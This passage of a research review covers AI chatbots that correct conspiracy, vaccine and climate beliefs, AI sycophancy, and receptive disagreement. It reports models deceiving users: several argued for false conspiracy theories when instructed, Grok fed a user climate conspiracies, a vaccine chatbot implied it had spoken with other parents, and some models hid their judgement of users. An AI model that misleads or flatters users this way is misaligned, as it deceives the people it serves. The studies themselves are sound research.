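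Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. In the expert group, 45% later described their partner in terms that showed they thought it was human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The result did not change when the researchers left out those who suspected an AI. Many people quit before the end, slightly more in the expert group (47.5% compared with 42.7%), but the result also held when the researchers assumed that these people had not changed their minds.

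About half the participants discussed a belief that most experts reject but that involves no conspiracy, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Their confidence in it fell by 5 points, compared with 10 for conspiracy theories. A parent who thinks vaccines cause autism but doesn't suspect a cover-up might be closer to the 5-point group.

A newer experiment, reported in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), found that it did matter whether people thought they were debating an AI or a human. When participants knew they were debating an AI, their belief in a COVID-19 conspiracy theory fell by 7.1 points, while it rose slightly in a control group. The effect was 5.9 points larger when participants thought they were debating a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, although they were debating the same model with the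 same instructions. The researchers had expected people to be more open to an AI than to a human.

Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI and less of a threat to their freedom to decide. Statistically, perceived neutrality accounted for much of the difference. But they gave these ratings after the conversation, so people who had been persuaded may have judged their partner more kindly. The researchers also left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. If those people were more suspicious by nature, removing them would have made the human label look better, although they resembled the other participants in initial belief, age and education.

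Ballot and colleagues offer two guesses about why their result differs from the earlier one. Health matters more to people personally than most conspiracy theories do (the most common topic in the 2024 experiment was the assassination of John F. Kennedy), and people may have grown warier of AI since then. An assistant cannot honestly claim to be a journalist, so the 7-point fall is the more realistic guide to what it might achieve on a health question. The result also weakens the idea that people who distrust officials will automatically regard a machine as neutral.

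### Beliefs about events that are still unfolding

An AI has much less evidence to draw on in the week after a shooting than when it argues about the Moon landings, which have been investigated for decades. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments run within days of such events. The first followed the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and analysed 472 believers in conspiracy theories about it. The second followed the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 and analysed 1,042. Participants discussed their theory with Google's Gemini, read a list of 15 checked facts about the event, or debated with Gemini whether cats or dogs make better companions.

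The evidence dialogue lowered belief by about 7 points in both experiments compared with the chat about pets, roughly half the usual effect for older theories. It also lowered belief more than the list of facts did, by 5.6 points for the Trump shooting and 6.5 for the Kirk killing. The list therefore lowered belief by only about a point. Since a single tailored message worked well in *Just the Facts*, the list was probably weak mainly because it did not address each person's particular reasons.

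Investigators knew almost nothing about the motives of the man who shot at Trump. In conversations about that shooting, Gemini relied less on evidence and argument than an AI did when debunking older theories. It spent more of its replies urging caution while little was known, recommending reliable sources and asking questions such as "What kind of evidence would support or challenge your suspicions?" It also distinguished between missing information and signs of a cover-up. More was known about Kirk's killer, and in conversations about him Gemini's approach was closer to the one used for older theories. The researchers did not vary these strategies, so we can't tell from the experiments which of them worked.

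An AI can also make embarrassing mistakes about recent events. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, Gemini wrongly told participants that he had not been murdered, probably because its training text predated the event. Excluding those conversations did not substantively change the immediate results, but a user who already suspects a cover-up could take such a denial as strong evidence of one.

In the Trump experiment, 32 people dropped out of the conversation about the shooting and three dropped out of the one about pets, which had half as many participants. That suggests that being contradicted led some people to leave, an effect that belief ratings do not measure. In the Kirk experiment, people left the two conversations at similar rates. The researchers counted everyone who left as having unchanged beliefs.

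Some evidence suggests that the effect carried over to later events. Two months after the first Trump shooting, police arrested a man over a second suspected attempt on Trump's life. Participants who had earlier discussed their theory with the AI were less likely to think that the truth about this event would stay hidden. But after the Kirk experiment, the researchers found no such effect on beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan.

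The conversations did not always restore trust in officials. Trust in the official explanation of the Trump shooting did not clearly rise, perhaps because no clear explanation existed yet. For the Kirk killing, trust rose by 5 points compared with the chat about pets, but not significantly more than it did among people who read the list of facts. Participants in the Trump experiment became less confident in their theories without clearly becoming more confident in the authorities, so an assistant may not need to defend the health agencies to change the parent's mind about autism.

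## Where AI dialogue does little, fades or misleads

Evidence dialogues have worked less well on vaccines and climate change than on most conspiracy theories. In a trial with nearly 1,300 parents, talking with a chatbot about a vaccine worked no better than reading a government web page about it.

### Chatbots against government web pages

The HPV vaccine protects against human papillomavirus, a common virus that can cause several kinds of cancer. For *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada who had a child old enough for the vaccine. On average, the parents put their chance of having the child vaccinated within a year at 27 out of 100.

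The researchers randomly assigned the parents to four groups. One received no message, and another spent at least three minutes reading government pages about the vaccine. The other two spent at least as long talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was instructed to persuade them to vaccinate. One version wrote at its usual length, and the other kept each reply to three sentences. Both opened with the concern the parent had rated highest in an earlier survey.

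| Group | Gain in intention straight afterwards (points) | After 15 days | After 45 days | Parents who gave no rating straight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government pages | 13.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 13% |
| Chatbot, usual length | 12.1 | 3.3 (could be chance) | 3.7 (could be chance) | 19% |
| Chatbot, short replies | 8.4 | 3.8 | 3.0 (could be chance) | 19% |
| No message | Comparison group | Comparison group | Comparison group | 10% |

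The immediate effects were 0.53 standard deviations for the government pages, 0.48 for the usual-length chatbot and 0.33 for the chatbot with short replies. The chatbot with short replies did 5 points worse than the pages, while the usual-length one did about as well as the pages.

After 45 days, only the pages had an effect that the researchers could distinguish from zero. Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026) reports that parents who had read the pages had higher intentions at that point than parents who had used a chatbot, but the differences were only 2 to 3 points and could be due to chance. The trial gives better evidence that chatbots offered no advantage than that the pages' effect lasted longer.

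No group reported significantly more vaccinations than the parents who received no message. HPV vaccination takes an appointment and often a visit to a doctor, so 45 days may have been too short. The estimates were also too imprecise to rule out a useful increase.

More parents dropped out of the chatbot groups, possibly because some disliked the conversation. But 53 of the 648 parents assigned to a chatbot never opened the second survey, so they can't have left because of the conversation, and others may have left because of technical problems. The parents who dropped out had been slightly more hesitant about vaccines in general. Sehgal and colleagues estimated the missing ratings statistically.

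Uneven dropout doesn't necessarily undermine a result. Costello and colleagues calculated how much it could have distorted the immediate effects in their experiments on the Trump and Kirk shootings, and found that it could not fully explain those effects. In the smaller Trump experiment, though, the AI's advantage over a list of facts became uncertain once they also allowed for chance.

### What the government pages' success means

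The trial counts against the broad claim that hesitant people reject official material, but hesitant parents are not necessarily distrustful. Parents in the trial rated their trust in public health agencies at 3.1 out of 5 on average. They rated the importance of side effects as a reason for not vaccinating at 70 out of 100, and "not believing in vaccinations" at only 32.

The researchers' tests provide little evidence on whether distrustful parents responded differently. In an earlier analysis of 930 parents, they found no sign that trust in health institutions changed the results, but they had not designed the trial to detect such differences. In a later analysis, they tested 13 characteristics, including trust in AI and political orientation, but not trust in health agencies.

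The pages also gave details beyond an official verdict. The American text reported that infections with the HPV types that cause most HPV cancers had fallen by 88% among teenage girls since vaccination began, and the British text listed common side effects. The assistant's first reply to the parent in the example gave no such details, so the pages' success does not show that citing agencies alone would have worked.

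A standard text did well here, but a list of facts barely changed beliefs about the two shootings. This may be because many parents share a few worries about vaccines, such as side effects, so a single page can answer most of them. Believers in a conspiracy theory often have more individual reasons, which a standard text can easily miss.

The parents' conversations are weak evidence of what helped. Intentions were higher after conversations in which the chatbot referred more to trusted experts, such as the child's doctor, and lower after those in which it dwelt more on safety concerns. But a parent who is worried about safety will steer the conversation towards it, so the worry could explain both the topic and the lower intention.

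### Other HPV trials

Two other trials had more encouraging results for chatbots, partly because they made different comparisons. In *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent*, American parents either talked with GPT-4 Turbo or read a CDC brochure. Talking with the AI raised their intent to vaccinate by about 4 points more than the brochure did. But Sehgal and colleagues point out that parents had to spend only one minute with the brochure and spent an average of twelve with the AI.

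In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou and colleagues (2025) gave parents of schoolgirls in China access to a chatbot for two weeks. By the end, 7.1% had vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of parents without the chatbot. Almost half of the parents with the chatbot had consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of those without it.

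Yet Hou and colleagues found that the chatbot did not make these parents more willing to vaccinate. Willingness started at over 70% and fell slightly in both groups. The chatbot may have helped already willing parents find out what to do next, which is useful but different from answering someone who thinks the agencies are lying. The comparison group received nothing in place of the chatbot, so a good leaflet might have had a similar effect.

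### Two different results on climate change

*The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism*, by Hornsey and colleagues, reports two experiments in which climate sceptics talked with ChatGPT. In the first, 949 participants became slightly less confident in their original views and slightly more willing to take environmental action. In the second, with 333 participants, general scepticism also fell modestly and support for climate policy rose modestly. Extending the conversation from three rounds to six made no difference, and the effect on scepticism did not last.

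Czarnek and colleagues were more optimistic in *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*. They asked 1,947 people to describe their main reservation about climate change or climate action. Some then discussed it with an AI, some discussed an unrelated topic, and others read a message about the scientific consensus.

The conversation substantially weakened people's reservations, while the consensus message did not. Both slightly improved general attitudes to climate action, but the conversation did more to increase willingness to make sacrifices and donations to a climate charity. About 35% to 40% of its effect remained after a month. The conversation worked less well for Republicans than for Democrats or Independents, but still reduced their reservations substantially.

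Several differences between the studies help explain the results:

- **Participants:** Hornsey's team recruited sceptics. Czarnek's team included people with any reservation, and one of the most common was feeling overwhelmed by the problem. Someone who feels overwhelmed may already accept the science.
- **Outcomes:** The largest effect in Czarnek's study was on the particular reservation that the AI had just addressed. General scepticism rests on many beliefs, so answering one of them may do little to change it. The effect on general attitudes was small in both studies.
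- **Comparison:** According to Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*, Hornsey's team compared the conversation with a press release summarising a climate science report. An unrelated chat is easier to beat.
- **Follow-up:** Hornsey's team found no remaining effect after two weeks. If their small initial effect had shrunk to a third, as in Czarnek's study, it would have been hard to detect with so few participants.

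The two studies are therefore more compatible than their titles suggest. An AI can often weaken a specific objection, but it rarely changes a person's whole outlook on climate change in a few minutes of conversation.

Czarnek's study also compares evidence with deference more directly than most. People's reservations barely changed after the consensus message but weakened when an AI answered them with facts. The AI also wrote more and responded to each person, so evidence alone may not explain the difference. The AI seldom appealed to people's values or cited sources from their own social group, and when it did, beliefs changed less.

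### Better answers without better judgement

A user who accepts a correction may be no better at judging the next claim. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), 67 people judged whether news headlines and their pictures were real or fake, in three sessions over four weeks. In each session they first judged four items alone, then discussed them with an AI and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

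Talking with the AI raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. This probably overstates the gain in ordinary use, because the researchers had removed six of the original 55 items after the AI misjudged them.

The improvement did not carry over to new items. When participants judged new items right after using the AI, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. They got worse at spotting fake news, while their accuracy on real news stayed about the same.

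It is less clear that using the AI damaged their judgement. Before they used it in the fourth week's session, their accuracy was only 6.8 points lower than at the start of the study, a difference that could be due to chance. Tiredness could explain some of the larger fall, which appeared at the end of 40-minute sessions. Rani and colleagues had no comparison group doing the same task without AI, so they could not separate the AI's influence from boredom or harder items.

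The study more firmly supports a more modest conclusion, that a month of persuasive conversations did not teach people to detect misinformation, though some participants thought it had. One complained in the first session that the AI had cited no sources, but said in the last that it had taught them to compare several credible ones. About a quarter of participants similarly became more confident in the AI, but participants overall did not get better at judging for themselves.

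Asking people questions may help them learn more than giving them the answer. Participants whose AI asked more guiding questions tended to do better on fake items afterwards, although they did slightly worse during the conversation. The researchers did not assign the questions at random, so later experiments would need to test whether the questions caused the improvement. However, the parent who asked about autism wanted an answer and might find a series of questions evasive or condescending.

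### Arguing people into conspiracy beliefs

An AI can also make people more confident in a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a theory. They randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it, and allowed the AI to lie in most of the experiments. A later check classed 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

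| AI model | Rise in belief when the AI argued for the theory (points out of 100) | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its usual safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only truthful arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

On average, the AI strengthened false beliefs about as easily as it weakened them, unless it had to be truthful. But large changes were more often towards accuracy. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points towards the AI's side, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

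Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to promote the theory and argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points. Newer models have since replaced those in the table, but this result shows that developers can build a capable model that usually refuses to mislead people in this way.

Participants could not easily tell from the AI's manner that it was misleading them. In the first two experiments, they rated it about equally unbiased whichever side it took, and they found its arguments stronger and its manner less adversarial when it supported the theory. Across all four experiments taken together, participants rated the AI that argued against the theory more favourably, so misleading people may not generally win better ratings. But a user's impression of fairness is a poor test of whether an assistant is telling the truth.

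Afterwards, the researchers told people that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. With ordinary GPT-4o, it fell by 15.4 points, ending 3.2 points below the start. These corrections came immediately, from researchers who knew that the person had been deceived, whereas someone misled at home may never be corrected.

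People were more cautious about spreading what they had heard. The share willing to post in support of a theory fell by about 24 percentage points after the AI argued against it, but rose by less than 9 points after Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for it. These were mock posts, but the results suggest that someone may find a theory more plausible and still hesitate to repeat it.

Telling GPT-4o to be truthful cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds without clearly weakening its arguments against them. In about 15% of conversations it failed to promote the theory, and often argued against it instead as it brought in accurate facts. In the rest, it could still mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, so an assistant can leave a user with a false belief even when its statements are true.

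### Should assistants try to change minds?

One objection to persuasive assistants is that they can change a person's mind without giving them a fair chance to judge the argument. Costello and colleagues point out that people cannot check every claim during a conversation. The AI in their experiments made about a dozen checkable claims per conversation, and it could persuade people whether or not those claims were sound. A user who reaches a true belief this way may have been lucky in which AI they used.

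The objection is stronger when the aim is hidden. Before the HPV conversations, parents read that the purpose was to see how people and AI discuss complicated topics. They also read, "Remember that AI is neutral and nonjudgmental." But the researchers had instructed the model to "very effectively persuade" parents to vaccinate. In one published conversation, the chatbot even referred to "many parents I've spoken with". Researchers sometimes withhold their aims to avoid influencing the results, but a company that did the same would give distrustful users good reason to be suspicious.

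It also matters whether the assistant is correcting a factual belief or influencing a decision. The parent in the example asked whether vaccines cause autism, and a direct "No" answers it. Pressing the parent to book an appointment goes further, because the decision also involves the parent's values and responsibility for the child. Supporters of vaccination campaigns can reply that the choice affects other people and that vaccines prevent serious disease. Government pages make that case openly, and readers know who is making it.

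A common reply to the autonomy objection is that an assistant can inform people without trying to persuade them. *Just the Facts* supports this, since belief fell about as much when the AI described the evidence as when it tried to persuade. An assistant that answered the parent's question, showed the studies and admitted their limits would respect the parent's judgement more than one that hid what it knew. Saying nothing about a false belief also has consequences, especially when the user has asked.

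But the AI that misled people with true statements shows that an assistant must select evidence fairly as well as avoid falsehoods. If one study of vaccines and autism had an awkward result, an assistant that left it out could not claim to be merely informing the parent. It should mention the result and explain how much weight it deserves compared with the other studies.

Some critics may worry that even honest answers make people dependent on AI. The news study partly supports that concern, although people also depend on doctors, teachers and reference books without becoming experts themselves. Dependence is more troubling when users cannot tell whether the source is reliable. An assistant that explains how to check its answer gives them some protection, even if most never check.

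### From paid experiments to ordinary use

The dispute also depends on how often people would have these conversations if researchers didn't arrange them. The HPV trial required three minutes of attention. Sehgal told Penn Engineering that hesitant parents might or might not choose to spend that long on a CDC page. They might spend longer with a chatbot, since parents used the usual-length chatbot for about 70 seconds longer than they spent on the pages. But climate sceptics often avoid climate information altogether, as Bago and colleagues note, and outside studies they aren't paid to ask ChatGPT about it.

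Most experiments also begin by asking participants to explain and rate a belief, which may reveal what the researchers hope to change. To make their study more natural, Remshard and colleagues asked 1,201 Americans concerned about climate change to find out which personal actions reduce emissions most, without saying that a test would follow. Some used an ordinary chatbot, some searched the web, and others used a chatbot the researchers had given climate facts and instructions to tailor its advice.

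People who used the ordinary chatbot ranked the actions no more accurately than people who received no help. The specially prepared chatbot improved rankings, but not significantly more than a web search did. It increased intentions to take effective action more than the search did. The participants already cared about the climate, so the study provides little evidence about distrustful users, but it does give reason not to assume that an everyday assistant will perform like one that researchers have carefully instructed.

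The GPT-3 audit described earlier also let participants approach the conversation as they wished once the researchers had set the topic, according to UW–Madison's *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change*. The climate doubters enjoyed it less than the others did. Paid participants may finish a conversation like this that ordinary users might quit.

Public assistants also don't always try to correct the user. The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025) reported on a test by the campaign group Global Witness, whose researchers posed as users with different views. Grok gave an apparently anti-science user false information and climate conspiracy theories that matched the user's beliefs. Such a user might feel fairly treated and keep using it.

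## How to disagree without flattery or condescension

An assistant that sides with a mistaken user tends to get better ratings than one that disagrees. Developers use ratings to train their models and to choose between versions, so they are tempted to build assistants that give in.

Some of the evidence comes from three experiments on personal disputes, with 2,405 American participants, described in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers told one version of the model to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper).

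Compared with the other group, people who talked with the agreeing version rated its replies 9% higher for quality, trusted it 8% to 9% more, and gave a 13% higher rating for how likely they were to use it again. They also felt more in the right about the conflict, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. In letters to the other person in a dispute, 50% of participants apologised or admitted fault after an agreeing reply, compared with 75% after a disagreeing one.

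These experiments compared approval with disapproval, partly because replies meant to be neutral often came across as approval. They don't show how users rate an assistant that calmly corrects one factual mistake. They also measured only what people said they would do, not whether they came back.

In 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models without special instructions and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. A chatbot may also agree more as it stores more details about a user, according to researchers at Penn State and MIT who followed 38 people's everyday conversations for two weeks.

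Flattery puts some people off. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of users' discussions of ChatGPT, quotes one user who wrote "I can't trust its evaluation". But users mentioned a loss of trust in only about 1.3% of the discussions, and other users valued the support.

### Agreement can pass for neutrality

People may also judge a chatbot's political bias by whether it agrees with them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 participants. Participants considered a chatbot unbiased when it validated their political views and highly biased when it challenged them.

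*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a first experiment about gun control and a second about abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Some participants talked with a chatbot instructed to affirm their view, and others with one instructed to question it. A control group discussed owning dogs and cats.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a chatbot that agreed with users made their attitudes 2.7 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4 points. A chatbot that disagreed with users made their attitudes 2.3 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity.

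An accurate assistant therefore risks seeming biased to the parent just by answering "No". Seeming biased could also make the answer less convincing, since people in the Leiden experiment who suspected ChatGPT of partisan bias were harder to persuade.

The evidence on this point is mixed. In Cheng's experiments, participants described the agreeing AI and the disagreeing AI as objective at the same rate, which the researchers measured by counting mentions of objectivity in participants' written comments (Stanford University, 2026). Those participants were discussing private conflicts, where a chatbot's politics hardly matter, while Rathje's were discussing partisan issues.

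In the third experiment, Rathje tried to separate the effects of validation from those of facts. The agreeing chatbot made attitudes more extreme mainly by presenting one-sided facts, but people enjoyed the conversation mainly because it validated them. This suggests that an assistant could make a conversation more pleasant without distorting the evidence. But the validating chatbot still took the user's side, which an assistant can't do when the user is wrong.

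### How ratings can reward inaccuracy

A company that chooses the assistant with the best ratings may reject the most reliable one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made four versions of the same OpenAI model by changing its instructions. The objective version had to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. Another had to be mildly agreeable, a third had to be strongly agreeable, and the ordinary version had no such instructions.

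The researchers first tested each version on factual questions, with a simulated user who repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. They then had 200 people discuss social media moderation, the four-day week and single-use plastics with one of the versions and rate it on five-point scales.

| Version | Correct answers after repeated pressure | Respect, compared with the objective version | Satisfaction, compared with the objective version |
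|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | Comparison group | Comparison group |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 0.78 higher | 0.64 higher |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% | 0.71 higher | 0.47 higher |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% | 0.81 higher | 0.52 higher |

People also trusted the objective version about half a point less than the ordinary one. The agreeable versions did no better than the ordinary version, perhaps because the ordinary version was already quite agreeable. On general knowledge questions without pressure, all four versions scored between 53% and 54%, so the gap in accuracy came from how they responded to being contradicted.

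The raters judged answers on policy topics, which had no correct answers. They never saw the wrong answers, so they did not knowingly prefer falsehoods. But a developer who relied on their ratings would still have passed over the version most likely to keep telling the parent "No".

The instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how often it agreed, so Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked being contradicted or disliked the way the objective version contradicted them.

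Users can also prefer a wrong answer to no answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less with invented ones and least with refusals. Explaining a refusal made it considerably more acceptable.

A correct answer can lower a chatbot's rating. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving a technical problem, one participant rated a chatbot as unreliable because it correctly identified a fault that the participant did not believe existed. Overall, participants rated a sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one about equally helpful and reliable.

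But people don't always want agreement. Song et al. (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, found that trust averaged 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that reinforced participants' views and 4.56 for one that opposed their views. An assistant can't give both sides of the vaccine question equal weight, but it can examine the parent's reasons as carefully as it examines the studies.

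### The four habits of conversational receptiveness

Yeomans, Minson and colleagues coined the term "conversational receptiveness" in 2020, after studying how people react to different ways of disagreeing. They identified four habits that help speakers show they have considered an opposing view without giving up their own. The parent's question about vaccines and autism shows how each habit could help an assistant or go wrong.

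| Habit | Possible wording | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging claims | "The timing may be one reason people suspect the vaccine." | Hedging the main finding makes a settled question sound open |
| Stressing agreement | "I agree that anything given to babies needs careful testing." | The assistant invents agreement to please the user |
| Acknowledging the other view | "You want an answer that doesn't depend on trusting the agencies." | The assistant repeats the user's concern and then ignores it |
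| Positive wording | "Large studies found that autism was equally common in both groups of children." | The assistant avoids saying "No" when that is the answer |

Hedging is the riskiest of these habits when the science is settled. The reply that Bhattacharjee and colleagues classed as sycophantic hedged by calling the link between vaccines and autism "complex and still debated". An assistant can avoid that mistake by hedging only what is uncertain, such as its guess about why the parent is worried.

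Positive wording can also conflict with giving a yes-or-no question the direct answer it needs, because words such as "no" and "not" tend to make a speaker sound less receptive.

Earlier studies linked receptive wording to better opinions of the person disagreeing, more willingness to talk again and greater persuasiveness. Most examined conversations between people, often about politics.

### Engaging with a view without yielding to it

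An assistant can engage with a user's view and still reject it, or give in to the view without engaging with it. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who likes a bad poem. A receptive critic understands why the user likes it but points out its flaws, while a sycophantic critic calls it excellent. Replying only "I like the poem" would be sycophantic without being receptive.

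The researchers studied posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts whose most popular comment said yes. Minson, who helped define receptiveness, co-wrote the paper, so independent tests of its conclusions would be especially useful.

To measure receptiveness, the researchers had an AI model rate features such as hedging, acknowledgement and negation. They weighted these features using 2,860 texts whose receptiveness people had already rated. The scores correlated at 0.48 with people's ratings, compared with 0.34 for existing software, so the measure is useful but rough.

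To measure yielding, researchers gave each model the same dispute twice, once as the user's own story and once as a neutral third-person account. A pair of answers scored 1 if the model blamed the person more in the neutral account, 0 if it blamed them less, and 0.5 if there was no difference. An average of 0.5 means the model did not favour the user. An average of 0.56 means the share of cases favouring the user was 12 percentage points higher than the share going against them.

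GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, so they hardly favoured the user. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. But the models differed considerably in how receptive they sounded. GPT-5.6 Terra already sounded highly receptive. Claude and Gemini sounded less receptive, but still more so than the human commenters.

The researchers then tried two ways of making Claude and Gemini write more receptively. They either told the model to do so, or had it write its answer and then use a separate tool to rewrite that answer without changing its judgement.

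| Model | Usual score for yielding | Told to be more receptive | Answered first, then rewrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Telling the models to be receptive made them favour the user more. Rewriting a finished answer made the replies much more receptive but hardly increased how much they favoured the user. For the parent's question, a developer could likewise have the assistant settle the answer and the evidence before it works on the wording.

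Isley and colleagues also showed that common tests for flattery can penalise receptive wording. They had an AI rewrite human comments to be more receptive while still telling the person they were in the wrong. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten comments scored much higher for "social sycophancy", which the tests measure by signs such as validation and indirectness. Training an assistant to do well on these tests could make it blunter without making it more honest.

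In a preregistered experiment, 200 people compared original replies with receptive rewrites that reached the same verdict, and they preferred the rewrites. They rated rewritten human comments 1.5 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale, but rewritten AI replies only 0.13 points higher. They also thought the person who had asked would be more likely to listen to the rewrite, and they were more willing to take a problem of their own to its writer. These preferences were much weaker when an AI had written the original, probably because AI replies were already fairly receptive.

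Readers who thought the person was in the wrong still preferred the receptive version, so sympathy for that person's side does not explain the result. But these readers were judging replies to someone else, and a person who has just been told "you're wrong" may be harder to please.

The low scores for yielding cover only one kind of influence in one kind of dispute, so they don't show that current models are free of sycophancy. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared models' private assessments of users' behaviour with what they told the users. Models that judged a user to be in the wrong often left that judgement out of their replies. Isley's comparison would miss this if a model softened its answers to both accounts equally.

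### Signs of condescension

Four signs of condescension are fairly easy to find in a reply about climate change:

- Unasked-for moral advice, such as ending an explanation of ice cores by telling the user to fly less.
- A diagnosis of the user's motives, such as "People often deny climate change because they are afraid of it."
- An explanation of something the user plainly knows, such as defining carbon dioxide for someone who has just quoted its concentration in the air.
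- Praise for asking, such as "Great question!", which can sound like a teacher encouraging a pupil.

*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) uses a similar category for replies that offer help but assume the user is not very competent. One of its examples begins "This is very easy, you just need to", although the person asking may have found it difficult.

Whether a reply is condescending or preachy depends more on context than on particular words. A definition of carbon dioxide is helpful to a twelve-year-old, and a user who asks what they can do about climate change has invited advice. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) found that AI models often labelled a passage as moralising because it contained a word such as "duty" or "responsibility", even when the writer was only describing or quoting someone. An automatic check for lecturing could make the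 same mistake with a neutral account of a debate about who should pay for climate damage.

Many distrustful users already think scientists feel superior to others, and an assistant that lectures them may reinforce that view. No study appears to have measured how much each sign of condescension annoys these users.

### Experiments on tone and moralising

Orders provoke more resistance than suggestions do. In *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026), 158 people imagined making choices such as eating a burger and fries or watering plants with a hose. A chatbot then tried to change their minds in one of three styles. In the direct style, it told them what they should not do and what they should do instead. In the polite style, it asked whether they had considered an alternative. In the third, it let a criticism slip, as if by accident, and then corrected itself.

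Participants who got the direct version felt more pressured and were less inclined to follow the advice. The polite version was generally the most persuasive and caused the least anger, but people found it dull. The staged slip was funnier and more surprising, and its persuasiveness fell between that of the other two. It also provoked some resistance. An assistant that pretends to make a slip is also deceiving the user.

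The result fits a wider review of health messages, *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026). According to the review, forceful wording makes people feel that their freedom is under threat, so they resist and are less likely to be persuaded. Cox and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people complied more, and felt less threatened, when someone made a direct request and told them they could refuse.

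These findings apply more to recommendations than to facts, so they give an assistant no reason to avoid telling the parent plainly that vaccines do not cause autism.

Few experiments seem to vary only how much an assistant moralises. The closest evidence is a correlation in the conspiracy dialogues, where belief tended to fall less in conversations with more moral or political judgements.

People do not always prefer a warmer style. *HumT DumT* (2025) found that when people chose between two AI replies, the ones they preferred were on average 4% less human-like, and also less warm. The preference for a less human-like tone was especially clear in a dataset with many questions about values.

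Warmth can also make people less careful. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), warmth increased participants' agreement with a chatbot's wrong answers but had no clear effect on their agreement with its right ones. Showing evidence therefore matters more when the assistant is friendly.

### What better wording might achieve

Friendliness alone does little to change beliefs, as *Just the Facts* found with conspiracy theories. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues rewrote the AI's replies in the style of a close friend, but this changed neither how right people felt nor how willing they were to make amends.

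Flattery may likewise affect how people feel about a conversation more than what they believe. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) analysed a voice experiment in which 616 people in Britain gave their views on feminism before and after either talking with GPT-4o or recording their own thoughts. The AI was sycophantic in 87% to 98% of its conversations, depending on its instructions.

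People found the sycophantic conversations more pleasant and persuasive and thought the AI's views were closer to their own, but their opinions did not change detectably more or less than other participants'. Because so few conversations were free of sycophancy, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The AI's instructions had a larger effect. When the researchers told it to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, opinions shifted towards that position by about one point on an 11-point scale.

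Despite these findings, receptive wording is still useful, because the parent may care about fair treatment even if their belief stays the same. Isley's readers were more willing to seek advice from someone who disagreed receptively, and Naveed and Fain's participants thought the objective assistant was less respectful. Both results suggest that wording could affect users' sense of fairness and willingness to return more than their beliefs. A parent who feels respected may also keep reading long enough to reach the evidence.

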